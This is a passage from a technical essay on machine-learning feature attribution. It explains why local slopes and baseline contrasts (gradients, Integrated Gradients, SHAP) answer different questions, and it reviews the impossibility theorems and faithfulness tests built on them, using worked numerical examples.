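SHAP values for individual sentences did somewhat better than the averages. In a second test, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features that were active in a given sentence. The signed effect correlated at 0.14 with the sentence's own SHAP values and at −0.31 with the averages. They conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. But 0.14 is also weak, and the study covers only one small model and one task.

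TCAV avoids cancellation by counting signs. Its score is the share of images for which a small move towards the concept would raise the class score. But a tiny slope counts as much as a large one. Schrouff and colleagues tested this on a network that detects whether a bar is vertical or horizontal and ignores whether it is red or green. TCAV nevertheless showed a significant effect of colour in two of the network's three layers. The influence was positive in the first two layers and negative in the third.

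Schrouff and colleagues replaced the count with an average of contrasts, computed as in Integrated Gradients. This average accounts for the size of each effect, and the irrelevant colour no longer appeared significant. Because it averages contrasts, its sign depends on the baseline, so a reader needs to know which images the researchers averaged over and what they compared them with.

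## What one reading cannot tell you about the other

The conversion between slopes and contrasts that works for linear models fails for nonlinear ones. Researchers have proved that, for nonlinear models, you can infer little about either number from the other without knowing more about the model.

### One map for both readings

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that no map with one number per feature can always satisfy both weak dependence (the attributions stay the same throughout a linear region) and their loose form of completeness (the score can be recovered from the attributions and the input together).

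Their example is a model with three rules:

- If neither feature exceeds 1, the score is x₁ + 3x₂.
- If both exceed 1, the score is 3x₁ + x₂.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.

With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives different rankings at three points that have the same slopes:

| Input | Score | Slopes | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
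| (2, 2) | 8 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 3, so their attributions are also 1 and 3. After that, each further unit adds 3 to x₁'s attribution and 1 to x₂'s. At (4, 4), the attributions are therefore 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 for x₁ and 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 for x₂.

Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two results counter-intuitive, because the score is more sensitive to x₁ at all three points. But the example itself is odd. Its score jumps to 0 as soon as only one feature exceeds 1, which can't happen in a ReLU network. A continuous model with the same scores, slopes and attributions at these points is

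f(x₁, x₂) = [x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1)] + [3x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)]

Each feature now has its own term, and Integrated Gradients returns the value of that term. At (1.5, 1.5), the x₁ term is 2.5 and the x₂ term is 3.5. So x₂ contributed more to the score, although increasing x₁ further would add more than increasing x₂ by the same amount.

The contrast with a baseline can also change sign while the slope stays the same. The score −x + 4·ReLU(x − 1) has slope −1 below x = 1 and slope 3 above it. With a baseline of 0, the contrast is −0.4 at x = 1.2 and +2 at x = 2, although the slope is 3 at both points.

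### What the proof assumes

If completeness has its usual meaning, the attributions in the table would have to add up to 6, 8 and 16 at the three points, but weak dependence requires them to be identical at all three.

The looser meaning needs a longer argument. Inside one linear region, the score of a model with D features is w₁x₁ + … + w_Dx_D + b, which is defined by the D slopes and the constant b. Under weak dependence, the map is calculated from these D + 1 numbers alone, but the map contains only D numbers. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that two different linear formulas must share a map. Someone with only the map and the input couldn't tell which formula applied, so they couldn't recover the score.

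The proof that two formulas share a map needs an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret don't state, which is that the map changes continuously as the slopes and the constant change. A continuous function from D + 1 numbers to D numbers always gives some different inputs the same output. Without continuity, counting the numbers isn't enough, because one number can encode two. For example, if a model has one feature, a slope of 12 and a constant of 34, a method could alternate the digits of the two and report 1324, and a reader who knew the trick could recover both. Similar codes exist for numbers with endless decimals.

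The assumption is mild. An attribution of 1324 would satisfy the definitions, but a reader could not interpret its sign or size. The impossibility therefore holds for attribution maps that people could use.

Srinivas and Fleuret note two exceptions, in which the slopes are enough for the version of completeness that uses a baseline. Either the network has no constants, or the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region. The loan example falls under the second exception, since a linear model has only one region.

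### Giving the constants their own scores

Their solution is to report more numbers. A ReLU network contains many constants, the biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret give each of them a score as well. They treat every bias as an extra input and prove that

f(x) = Σ (feature × its slope) + Σ (bias × its slope)

where a bias's slope is the rate at which the score changes as that bias increases. They call the feature slopes and the bias products together the full gradient.

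The continuous model above has two biases, the −1 inside each ReLU. When both features exceed 1, raising the first bias raises the score at a rate of 2, so its product is −2. The second bias has a rate of −2 and a product of +2. The full gradient is therefore the same at all three points:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Slope for x₁ | 3 |
| Slope for x₂ | 1 |
| First bias | −2 |
| Second bias | +2 |

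At (4, 4), gradient × input gives the features 12 and 4, the biases of −2 and +2 cancel, and the total is the correct score of 16. The biases also account for the gap between gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, because adding −2 to 12 and +2 to 4 gives the Integrated Gradients values of 10 and 6.

The full gradient also deals with saturation without a baseline. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns 0 to x and the whole score of 1 to the constant at the front. Srinivas and Fleuret see not having to choose a baseline as an advantage, but part of the explanation then concerns the network's internal constants. A loan applicant can't act on being told that a bias contributed 1 point, and doesn't learn how the application compares with anyone else's.

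For images, FullGrad combines everything into one map, which can't have both properties either. The standard version also takes absolute values, so it has no signs. A version that kept the signs did better than the standard one in a test that involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, but worse in tests that only involved identifying which pixels mattered.

### Guessing nearby behaviour from a contrast

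The next question is whether a user who has only contrasts can learn anything about slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that in the worst case the answer is no. Their theorem has four premises:

- **Completeness:** the usual property, with either one baseline or a sample of them.
- **Linearity:** adding two models adds their attributions.
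- **A rich class of models:** the model could be any of a wide range of functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- **A distant baseline:** the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy the first two.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's score rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. A user who ignores the attributions and guesses "rises" 70% of the time will be right for 70% of the models whose score rises and 30% of those whose score falls. The two rates add up to 100% for any way of guessing blindly. According to the theorem, no rule for inferring the answer from the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

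The construction behind it starts with any behaviour near the input and compensates for it farther away. Take one feature with a value of 3, a baseline of 0, and three models made of straight lines:

| Model | Score at 0 | At 2.9 | At 3 | At 3.1 | Slope at 3 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.9 | 3 | 3.1 | +1 | +3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −20 | +3 |

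Models A, B and C all give the feature an attribution of +3. Near the input, increasing the feature raises A's output, leaves B's unchanged and sharply lowers C's. We therefore can't infer from the attribution alone how a model's output responds to small changes in the feature.

The construction extends to several features as a sum of one such term per feature. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley assign each feature the change in its own term, so a counterexample can have any combination of contrasts and slopes.

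The table also shows why the baseline has to be far from the input for the signs to differ. With a baseline of 2.9, the contrasts would be +0.1, 0 and −2, and their signs would match those of the slopes, because the interval between the baseline and the input would be too short for opposite changes to offset the slope at the input.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it succeeds at the same task if the changes are small enough. In the table, the slopes of +1, 0 and −20 correctly describe what happens within 0.1 of the input, but the gradient alone doesn't show where this range ends. It also doesn't show how the score at the input compares with the score at 0, since a model could behave exactly like A between 2.9 and 3.1 and have any score at 0.

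### How often the sign misleads

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average. For a simple family of models, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong local direction between 25% and 50% of the time, where 50% is no better than tossing a coin. The proof assumes that the baseline values average zero, but the formal statement omits this condition.

A simpler calculation produces the same range. Suppose the feature is above its baseline value, and the score has one slope near the input and another on the rest of the path. Draw the two slopes independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The sign of the contrast depends on the average of the two slopes, weighted by how much of the path each one covers:

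| Share of the path with the nearby slope | Contrast has the wrong sign for the nearby slope |
|---|---|
| One half | 25% |
| One quarter | 40% |
| One tenth | 46% |
| Almost none | 50% |

The contrast with a baseline gives less information about how the model behaves near the input as the neighbourhood considered gets smaller relative to the distance to the baseline. The neighbourhood is usually comparatively small when the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image.

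The calculation treats the two slopes as unrelated, so it overestimates the error for many real features. If a longer credit history never lowers a score, the slopes have the same sign everywhere and the contrast is never wrong in this way. The 25–50% range therefore depends on the assumed family of models and can't serve as an error rate for trained networks.

### Recourse and spurious features

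Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with trained networks on two practical tasks. One was recourse, which means finding a change to a feature that would improve a person's outcome. The other was detecting spurious features, which a model should ignore but may be using, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Both tasks concern the model's behaviour, so researchers can check an answer by altering the input and running the model again.

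Ten networks were trained on each of eight datasets, and the results were reported as ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the share of true cases a method catches against its rate of false alarms, and guessing produces a diagonal line. All the attribution methods failed on images, so switching between them wouldn't have solved the problem.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), explains more precisely what recourse demands of an attribution. Their definition has three parts:

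1. The person can change their features by at most a certain distance. Further limits can apply, for example that age can only increase.
2. The person has a goal, such as raising a credit score by a given amount.
3. If some reachable change meets the goal, the attributions must point towards such a change.

The last part treats the attributions as a direction to move in, with positive numbers meaning "increase this feature" and negative ones "decrease it".

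Fokkema and colleagues show how Integrated Gradients fails with the score f(x) = e^(−x²), which has a single peak of 1 at x = 0. Suppose this is a risk score that the person wants to at least halve, and the baseline is 0. The contrast is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at the peak:

| Position | Score | Contrast | Slope | Which way lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0.37 | −0.63 | +0.74 | Left |
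| x = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| x = 1 | 0.37 | −0.63 | −0.74 | Right |

If the person can move by at most 0.9, reading the −0.63 as "move left" is right at x = −1 but wrong at x = 1, where only a move to the right lowers the score. Reversing the sign would fix the second case but make the first one wrong. The slope has opposite signs at the two points, so the person can lower the score from either one by moving against the slope.

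At the peak, however, the slope doesn't help either, because it is zero. That suggests that changing the feature would not affect the score, although a large enough step in either direction would halve it. The slope correctly predicts that very small steps have almost no effect, but recourse usually requires larger ones.

This failure is an instance of a general theorem that applies to both readings. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can always provide recourse and also be robust, meaning that its attributions change continuously with the input. Suppose the score is x², and a person can change x by up to 1 and wants to raise the score by 0.5. Only decreasing x works below −0.25, and only increasing it works above 0.25, so the attribution must be negative in the first range and positive in the second. A robust attribution must then be zero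 somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would succeed.

They also tested LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on a model that accepts profile pictures if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and one version of LIME pointed to a change that would increase the contrast. For another, every method gave a flat map, and following it would have had no effect. Darkening the background enough would have got either picture accepted.

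If they had to choose between recourse and robustness, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness. That leads to counterfactual explanations, which give the closest input with the desired outcome. For the person at x = 1, the explanation would be "move to about 1.3", where the score is half of 0.37. Such explanations provide recourse by construction whenever a reachable change exists, but two nearly identical people on either side of a peak can get opposite advice.

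Counterfactual explanations also leave out information that attributions provide. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that a single counterfactual shows which features to change, but it doesn't rank them by their effect on the score and doesn't have to account for the whole score.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses counterfactual inputs as SHAP's baseline. For example, it compares a refused applicant's features with those of similar applicants whom the model would accept. It also reports a separate trend for each feature, calculated from the applicant and the counterfactuals. This is useful because the sign of a contrast doesn't show whether the feature should go up or down.

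Because each model has its own counterfactuals, the attributions for a sum of two models generally don't equal the sum of their attributions. The method therefore lacks linearity, so Bilodeau and colleagues' proof of failure doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't show that the method works.

### A list of contrasts is not a direction

Contrasts can mislead as directions even when the model is linear and the user knows it perfectly. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where the score is 2. The slopes are (1, −1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives

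- x₁: 1 × 1 = 1
- x₂: (−1) × (−1) = 1

Each number is correct. Having x₁ at 1 instead of 0 raised the score by 1, and so did having x₂ at −1 instead of 0. But if a scientist treats (1, 1) as a direction and increases both features equally, the two effects cancel. The score is still 2 at (2, 0) and at (11, 9).

As with credit use in the loan example, x₂ raised the score by being below its baseline value, so decreasing it further would raise the score more. The slopes, (1, −1), give the right direction.

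Hui and colleagues wanted directions because they hoped to learn which patterns in the Pacific lead to El Niño, the periodic warming of its eastern part. They trained three kinds of neural network on 10,000 years of simulated climate and explained a forecast of one extreme event ten months ahead. Two of their scores match the two readings:

- **Sensitivity** is the effect of a tiny step in the explanation's direction, as a share of the largest effect that a step of that size could have.
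- **Attribution** measures how well the direction accounts for the forecast. They take the part of the input's departure from the average state that lies along the direction, add only this part to the average state, and compare the resulting change in the forecast with the full difference. A perfect match scores 1.

In the small example, (1, 1) scores zero on both. The results for the trained networks were:

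| Method | Score | Fully connected | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | Sensitivity | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Gradient | Attribution | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.037 |
| Integrated Gradients | Attribution | 0.14 | 0.035 | 0.67 |

The gradient captures sensitivity perfectly by definition, but on two of the three networks its direction reproduced the difference from the average state poorly. The slope at an extreme state need not describe the path from the average state to that extreme.

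The attribution score measures whether a list of attributions works as a direction, which Integrated Gradients wasn't designed to produce. The method's low scores don't mean that its attributions failed to add up. Hui and colleagues averaged the slope over 1,024 points, and the usual completeness check concerns the sum of the attributions, which the score doesn't use. The scores also come from a single forecast.

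Their own method combines slopes from the whole training set with the input's departure from the average. Its attribution scores were 0.90, 0.83 and 0.95, and nudging the simulated ocean along its directions generally produced a strong event ten months later. However, its signs show how to move further from the average state, which can raise or lower the forecast. In the small example, it gives (1, −1), scaled to length 1. At the input (−1, 1), it gives (−1, 1), and a step in that direction lowers the score.

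### How much the theorems prove

One may object that the worst case is too strict a standard, since training seems likely to produce only rarely a model like Model C, which climbs to 5 and then drops steeply just before the input. If we knew that a network had no such bends near the input, a contrast could be good evidence about the slope.

But people use attributions because they don't know the model's shape. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines how much a user has to know beforehand. It starts with all the functions that the model could be, given its prediction for one input. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows these candidates to a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels.

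By this standard, both readings can fail:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with scores between −1 and 1 | A function whose slopes are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

The gradient fails because a function's slope can change sharply over a very short distance. For example, x + 0.01·sin(1000x) looks like a straight line with a slope of 1, but tiny ripples make its slope vary between −9 and 11. Where the slope is −9, a tiny increase in x lowers the score, but any increase of more than 0.02 raises it. Limiting the size of the slope isn't enough to prevent this, so Günther and colleagues also limit how quickly the slope changes.

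For SHAP, the argument is closer to that of Bilodeau and colleagues. A deep tree can fit any finite set of examples within tiny regions and still have enough freedom elsewhere to produce the required SHAP values. SHAP remains uninformative even when each feature has its own term, if those terms can be arbitrarily deep trees.

An "uninformative" attribution can still be correct. The slope of −9 is exact, and a SHAP value still gives the feature's share of the difference from the average. The result concerns what a user can infer about the model's behaviour on other inputs. It also weakens the case for preferring gradients based on the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, since gradients succeed only when changes are small enough, and a user can't tell from the gradient how small that is.

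Günther and colleagues suggest that developers supply the missing knowledge, for example by reporting the gradient together with a radius and a limit on how quickly the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that this makes the gradient informative for functions with slopes of limited size. They find it hard to imagine that these explanations would be appropriate without such additions under the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

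Another objection is that Bilodeau and colleagues test contrast methods on a question these methods were not designed to answer. Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the difference between two scores among the features. The attribution of +3 is correct in this sense for all three models in the table, and the theorem doesn't contradict that.

This defence is sound for the methods but not for many of their uses. Someone who reads a red bar as advice to increase a feature is asking how the model behaves near the current input, whatever the method's designers intended. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that the task should be defined before choosing a method.

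Sarpong and Commey interpret the theorem as a choice about which mathematical properties to keep. They are right that the theorem doesn't apply to a method without completeness or linearity. But a method that gives every feature zero also lacks completeness, and users learn nothing from it. Anyone who drops a property still has to show that the new attributions can be used to answer the question.

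Once the question is precise, it may be simpler to skip attributions and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues show that evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. If a loan applicant wants to know whether any realistic change to two or three features would get the loan approved, the lender can draw such changes at random and score each one. If at least 5% of them would lead to approval, 60 draws have about a 95% chance of finding one, regardless of how nonlinear the model is or how many features it has.

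Running the model has limits too. If only one change in 10,000 would succeed, 60 draws will almost certainly miss it, and a directed search would be better. Someone must also decide which changes count as realistic. A person who receives only a printed explanation can't run the model.

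## Tests and comparisons that favour one reading

Researchers usually test whether attributions are faithful to a model by changing the input and checking whether the score changes as the attributions predict. The tester must first decide what an attribution's sign means. In the loan example, credit use has a slope of −0.03 and a contrast of +0.9, and replacing the applicant's 20% with the baseline's 50% lowers the score by 0.9. Suppose the tester assumes that removing a feature lowers the score if its attribution is positive and raises the score if it is negative. The contrast then passes and the slope fails, but only because the tester treats the slope as a contrast. Multiplying the slope by the 30-point increase also gives the correct fall of 0.9.

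### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues built the contrast reading into their test, Sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any n features to add up to the drop in score from removing those features together.

In nonlinear models, the summed attributions for a set of features generally don't match the drop in score when those features are removed, so Ancona and colleagues measured how closely the two correlate for each method. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation across those sets. They averaged the result over a thousand inputs and repeated the test for values of n from one to about 80% of the features.

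In the loan example with n = 1, the contrasts have a correlation of 1. The slopes have a correlation of −0.04, about what random numbers would average, even though the slopes describe the model exactly.

The best contrast method also depends on n. Occlusion's correlation is perfect at n = 1 by construction, but it fell in every experiment as n grew, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better when n was large. When Ancona and colleagues erased pixels from a handwritten zero, following occlusion's ranking lowered the score faster at first, but following Integrated Gradients' ranking lowered it more after about 20 pixels. They conclude that occlusion better describes the effect of each feature alone, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many features.

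### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues proposed a more flexible measure. Let I be the list of amounts that the tester subtracts from the features. Then

infidelity = average of [(I₁φ₁ + … + I_dφ_d) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The first part is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the second is the actual drop, so lower infidelity is better. The tester chooses the changes to average over, and this choice determines which reading does well. For f(x) = 4x − x² at x = 3, the slope is −2, and the average slope from a baseline of 0 is +1:

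| Change in x | Actual drop | Slope: predicted drop | Squared error | Average slope: predicted drop | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2.9 | −0.19 | −0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.084 |
| 3 to 0 | 3 | −6 | 81 | 3 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues prove the general version. If the tester changes one feature at a time by ever smaller amounts, the best attributions approach the gradient. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attributions, once multiplied by the input, are those given by occlusion. A third way of choosing the changes leads to Shapley values. Each method therefore scores best on a test built from its own definition, and a low infidelity means little unless the researcher also reports which changes were used.

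The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, so it suits attributions that are slopes or average slopes. A test for contrasts instead adds up the attributions of the removed features.

A test labelled "local" may still involve large changes. Yeh and colleagues tested local attributions on handwritten digits by replacing the image with a noisy version of the baseline. The gradient had an infidelity of 4.12, and Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication had 2.75. This shows that average slopes predict a large change better than slopes at the input do, but it isn't evidence about small changes.

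Another test compared infidelity with human judgement. Sixteen people saw explanations of networks that relied on either a photograph or its caption, and guessed which one each network used. They were right 88% of the time with the lowest-infidelity attributions, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 47% with the gradient. However, they only had to find the part of the image that mattered, which doesn't require knowing whether an attribution is positive or negative.

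### Replacing features one after another

Another common test replaces the features in the order of their attributions:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace them with their baseline values one after another, recording the score each time.
3. Repeat from the lowest attribution to the highest.
4. Measure the area between the two curves. A larger area is better, because the score should fall early in the first run and late in the second.

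Iselborn and colleagues call the new score minus the previous one the prediction change. In the loan example, the test produces these scores:

| Ranked by | Highest first | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.8, 0.9, 0.4, 1.3, 2.7 | 1.8, 3.2, 4.1, 3.6, 2.7 |
| Slope | 1.8, 3.2, 2.7, 1.8, 2.7 | 1.8, 2.7, 1.8, 1.3, 2.7 |

The gaps between the two runs add up to 8.3 for the contrasts and −1.9 for the slopes. A random order would average zero, so the exact slopes of a linear model do worse than chance. This is mostly due to credit history. It is replaced first because it has the highest positive slope, but replacing 3 years with 10 raises the score.

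Iselborn and colleagues examined this bias on two datasets: 8,290 credit records with 20 features, labelled by whether the borrower repaid, and 77,227 photographs of skin lesions, about 80% of them benign. They trained a linear model and a deep network on each and tested seven attribution methods, along with random attributions and, for the photographs, edge detectors. Counting every combination of settings, they had 4,744 setups, but 4,530 of these are versions of LIME, so the total overstates how extensively they tested the other methods. The gradient has no settings to vary and accounts for only four setups.

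On all four models, the baseline-oriented methods scored better on prediction change than the local ones. The gradient scored only slightly better than random attributions, even on the linear models, whose behaviour it describes correctly. The researchers also prove that attributions satisfying Sensitivity-n at every step, for every n, get the best possible result, provided the ranking stays the same as features are replaced.

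The pseudo-local variant of Integrated Gradients leaves out only the final multiplication, so comparing the two methods isolates that step's effect. The variant consistently scored lower on prediction change. DeepLIFT combined with SHAP showed the same pattern.

### Accounting for direction

To fix the test, we need to know when it misjudges a correct slope. The four loan features cover every case:

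| Feature | Slope | Replacement moves it | Change in score | Change the test counts as correct | Verdict on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Positive | Down | −0.5 | Fall | Right |
| Credit history | Positive | Up | +1.4 | Fall | Wrong |
| Credit use | Negative | Up | −0.9 | Rise | Wrong |
| Recent inquiries | Negative | Down | +0.9 | Rise | Right |

All four slopes are correct, but the test rejects the two whose features are below their baseline values. A slope's sign gives the direction the output moves when the feature increases, and replacing either of these features with its baseline value does increase it. The test is scored as if every replacement were a decrease, so it expects the opposite sign.

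Iselborn and colleagues describe the failures differently, writing that the test goes wrong when a feature with a positive attribution decreases. But by their own definition of prediction change, the score falls when such a feature (income, for example) decreases, as the test requires.

Their solution, Directed Prediction Change, multiplies each change in score by two signs. Written consistently with their definitions, it is

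directed change = sign of the attribution × sign of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × change in score

For a correct slope in a linear model, this is always a drop. The four features give −0.5, −1.4, −0.9 and −0.9. The formula printed in the paper uses the sign of the feature's new value instead of the sign of the difference. The researchers replace features with an average of zero, so that sign would be zero and cancel every step. Their software therefore presumably uses the sign of the difference.

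With the correction, it also makes sense to rank features by the absolute value of their attributions rather than by signed value, because a strongly negative slope now produces as large a drop as a strongly positive one.

The directed version reversed the preference. On the linear models, the gradient now did much better than the other methods, and on the credit data, DeepLIFT with SHAP often did worse than random attributions. The methods' results overlapped more for the deep networks. The pseudo-local variant of Integrated Gradients now scored higher than the original, clearly on the credit data and less clearly on the photographs.

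In curved models, the directed test still doesn't measure local behaviour, because it moves each feature all the way to its baseline. For 4x − x² at x = 3, replacing x with 0 lowers the score by 3. The correct slope at the input, −2, gives a directed change of +3 and fails, while the average slope between baseline and input, +1, gives −3 and passes. The test therefore favours average slopes over slopes at the input. Iselborn and colleagues suggest trying smaller changes in future work.

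### How well the directed test matches infidelity

Iselborn and colleagues compared their test with a local version of infidelity that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Since low infidelity and high directed change are both good, agreement appears as a negative rank correlation:

| Model | All methods except LIME | LIME only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit, deep | −0.42 | +0.70 |
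| Skin lesions, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin lesions, deep | −0.42 | −0.64 |

For LIME on the deep credit model, settings that do well on one test mostly do badly on the other. Iselborn and colleagues think the infidelity test is at fault, because many settings got almost identical infidelity values and some outliers came from versions of LIME that gave every feature an attribution near zero. They count these cases in favour of their own test. Their explanation is plausible, but the size of the changes to the inputs may matter too, since a nonlinear model can respond differently to a little noise than to having features replaced by their averages.

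The small number of LIME settings on the Pareto front is not evidence that the two tests agree, though they take it as a sign of strong agreement. The front contains the settings that no other setting beats on both tests. It had between 9 and 21 settings per model, out of 729 or 1,536, but two unrelated rankings would put only about 7 or 8 there on average.

The directed test's practical advantages are clearer. Infidelity depends on random samples, and the researchers used 640 model evaluations per photograph to make it reliable. The directed test needs 40 evaluations and gives the same result every time. On one graphics processor, it cut the median running time for the skin-lesion data from 5,714 to 577 seconds. The same runs also provide the ordinary prediction change, so a researcher can test for both readings without running the model again.

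The directed test is weaker on images because each of its 20 steps replaces many pixels at once. The test adds up the pixels' attributions and their changes before taking the signs, which can mix opposite directions. Suppose a step moves two pixels to their baseline values. The first has a slope of 3 and starts 1 below its baseline, and the second has a slope of −1 and starts 2 above. The slopes add up to +2 and the differences from baseline to +1, so the test counts the slopes as correct only if the score falls. The score rises by 3 + 2 = 5, so the test marks two correct slopes as wrong.

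### Removing pixels and retraining

An image with most of its pixels replaced looks unlike anything in the training data, so its score may fall for that reason alone. The remove-and-retrain test, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by removing the pixels with the highest attributions from every image and training a new network on the altered images. Low accuracy in the new network counts in the attribution method's favour, because it suggests that the informative pixels are gone. Many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

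*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces much of this result to the sign of the attributions. Removing the highest attributions first leaves the most negative pixels in the image, and these can be very informative. The paper's extended version (2025) shows a handwritten 7 whose negative pixels form a 1. Those pixels count against "7" because they also fit another digit. If the test leaves them in images of 7 but removes the same stroke from images of 1, where it is positive evidence, the stroke becomes a reliable mark of a 7, and the new network learns to use it and stays accurate.

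A pixel can get a negative attribution even when it raises the raw value for its class. Suppose three classes start with equal raw values, and a feature adds 1 to the first, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. The first class's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.24 because the second class's raw value rose more. The feature would therefore get a positive attribution for the first class's raw value and a negative one for its probability. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor.

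They recommend the opposite test, which keeps the pixels with the highest attributions and removes the rest. High accuracy is then better. Both tests below removed 90% of the pixels, and the numbers are the retrained networks' accuracies in percent:

| Attributions | Digits: removed | Digits: kept | CIFAR-10: removed | CIFAR-10: kept | STL-10: removed | STL-10: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
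| Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Gradient | 88.9 | 94.4 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are collections of small photographs. Every method does worse than random when the test removes the highest attributions, and Integrated Gradients does worst on digits. Integrated Gradients comes first on all three datasets when the test keeps the highest attributions, although its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs.

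Cai and colleagues regard this second ranking as a sign that the new test works, because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to rank first. But the test measures a contrast, namely which pixels are useful when they are present instead of replaced. On both sets of photographs, networks trained on the pixels with the highest gradients were slightly less accurate than networks trained without them. The researchers suggest that the signs may have been wrongly assigned. A simpler explanation for gradients is that a positive gradient does not mean the pixel's present value supports the class.

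Another remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their attributions. Cai and colleagues tried this while retraining only the network's last layer. On digits, removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients cut accuracy to 11.35%, about what a network would get by always guessing the same digit. On CIFAR-10, no method did better than removing pixels at random.

Combining signed and unsigned rankings in one comparison is also misleading. The original study included variants of Integrated Gradients that squared the attributions or took their variance, and it concluded that keeping the top pixels was a poor way to tell methods apart. According to the extended version, the removal test only seemed to distinguish methods better because the unsigned variants did not have the sign problem.

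Tests don't always favour baseline-oriented methods either. Cai and colleagues combined the keep test with the unsigned removal test on ImageNet photographs, measuring the gap between the two accuracy curves. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 and SmoothGrad 9.6 on ResNet-50, but on SwinT, a transformer, Integrated Gradients fell to 3.3 and SmoothGrad rose to 14.4. The researchers suspect the cause is long stretches of saturation on the path from the baseline, or effects that cancel along it. Adding noise to the path raised the score to about 30 on both networks.

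### Disagreement between methods

Many users compare attribution methods by checking whether they agree, without running any test. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 19 counted opposite signs as a disagreement. One of them had seen a bankruptcy contribute positively to a loan denial in one explanation and negatively in another, and concluded that only the first explanation supported the model's prediction.

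Yet 24 of the 25 also said that attribution values aren't comparable across methods, because the methods calculate different things. The same reasoning applies to the signs.

Krishna and colleagues used the interviews to define six measures of agreement between explanations. One, sign agreement, is the share of the top k features that appear in both explanations with the same sign. With k set to 4 to include every loan feature, the slopes and contrasts have a sign agreement of only 0.5, although both lists are correct.

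The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets and models. On records of criminal defendants, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The patterns were generally the same on credit data. The researchers describe this as a dichotomy among gradient-based methods and don't explain it, but it is the division between methods that measure local slopes and methods that measure contrasts with a baseline.

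The division was less clear for images. Krishna and colleagues report low agreement between pairs of gradient-based methods at the level of single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both replace whole patches and so measure contrasts, had a sign agreement of 0.92.

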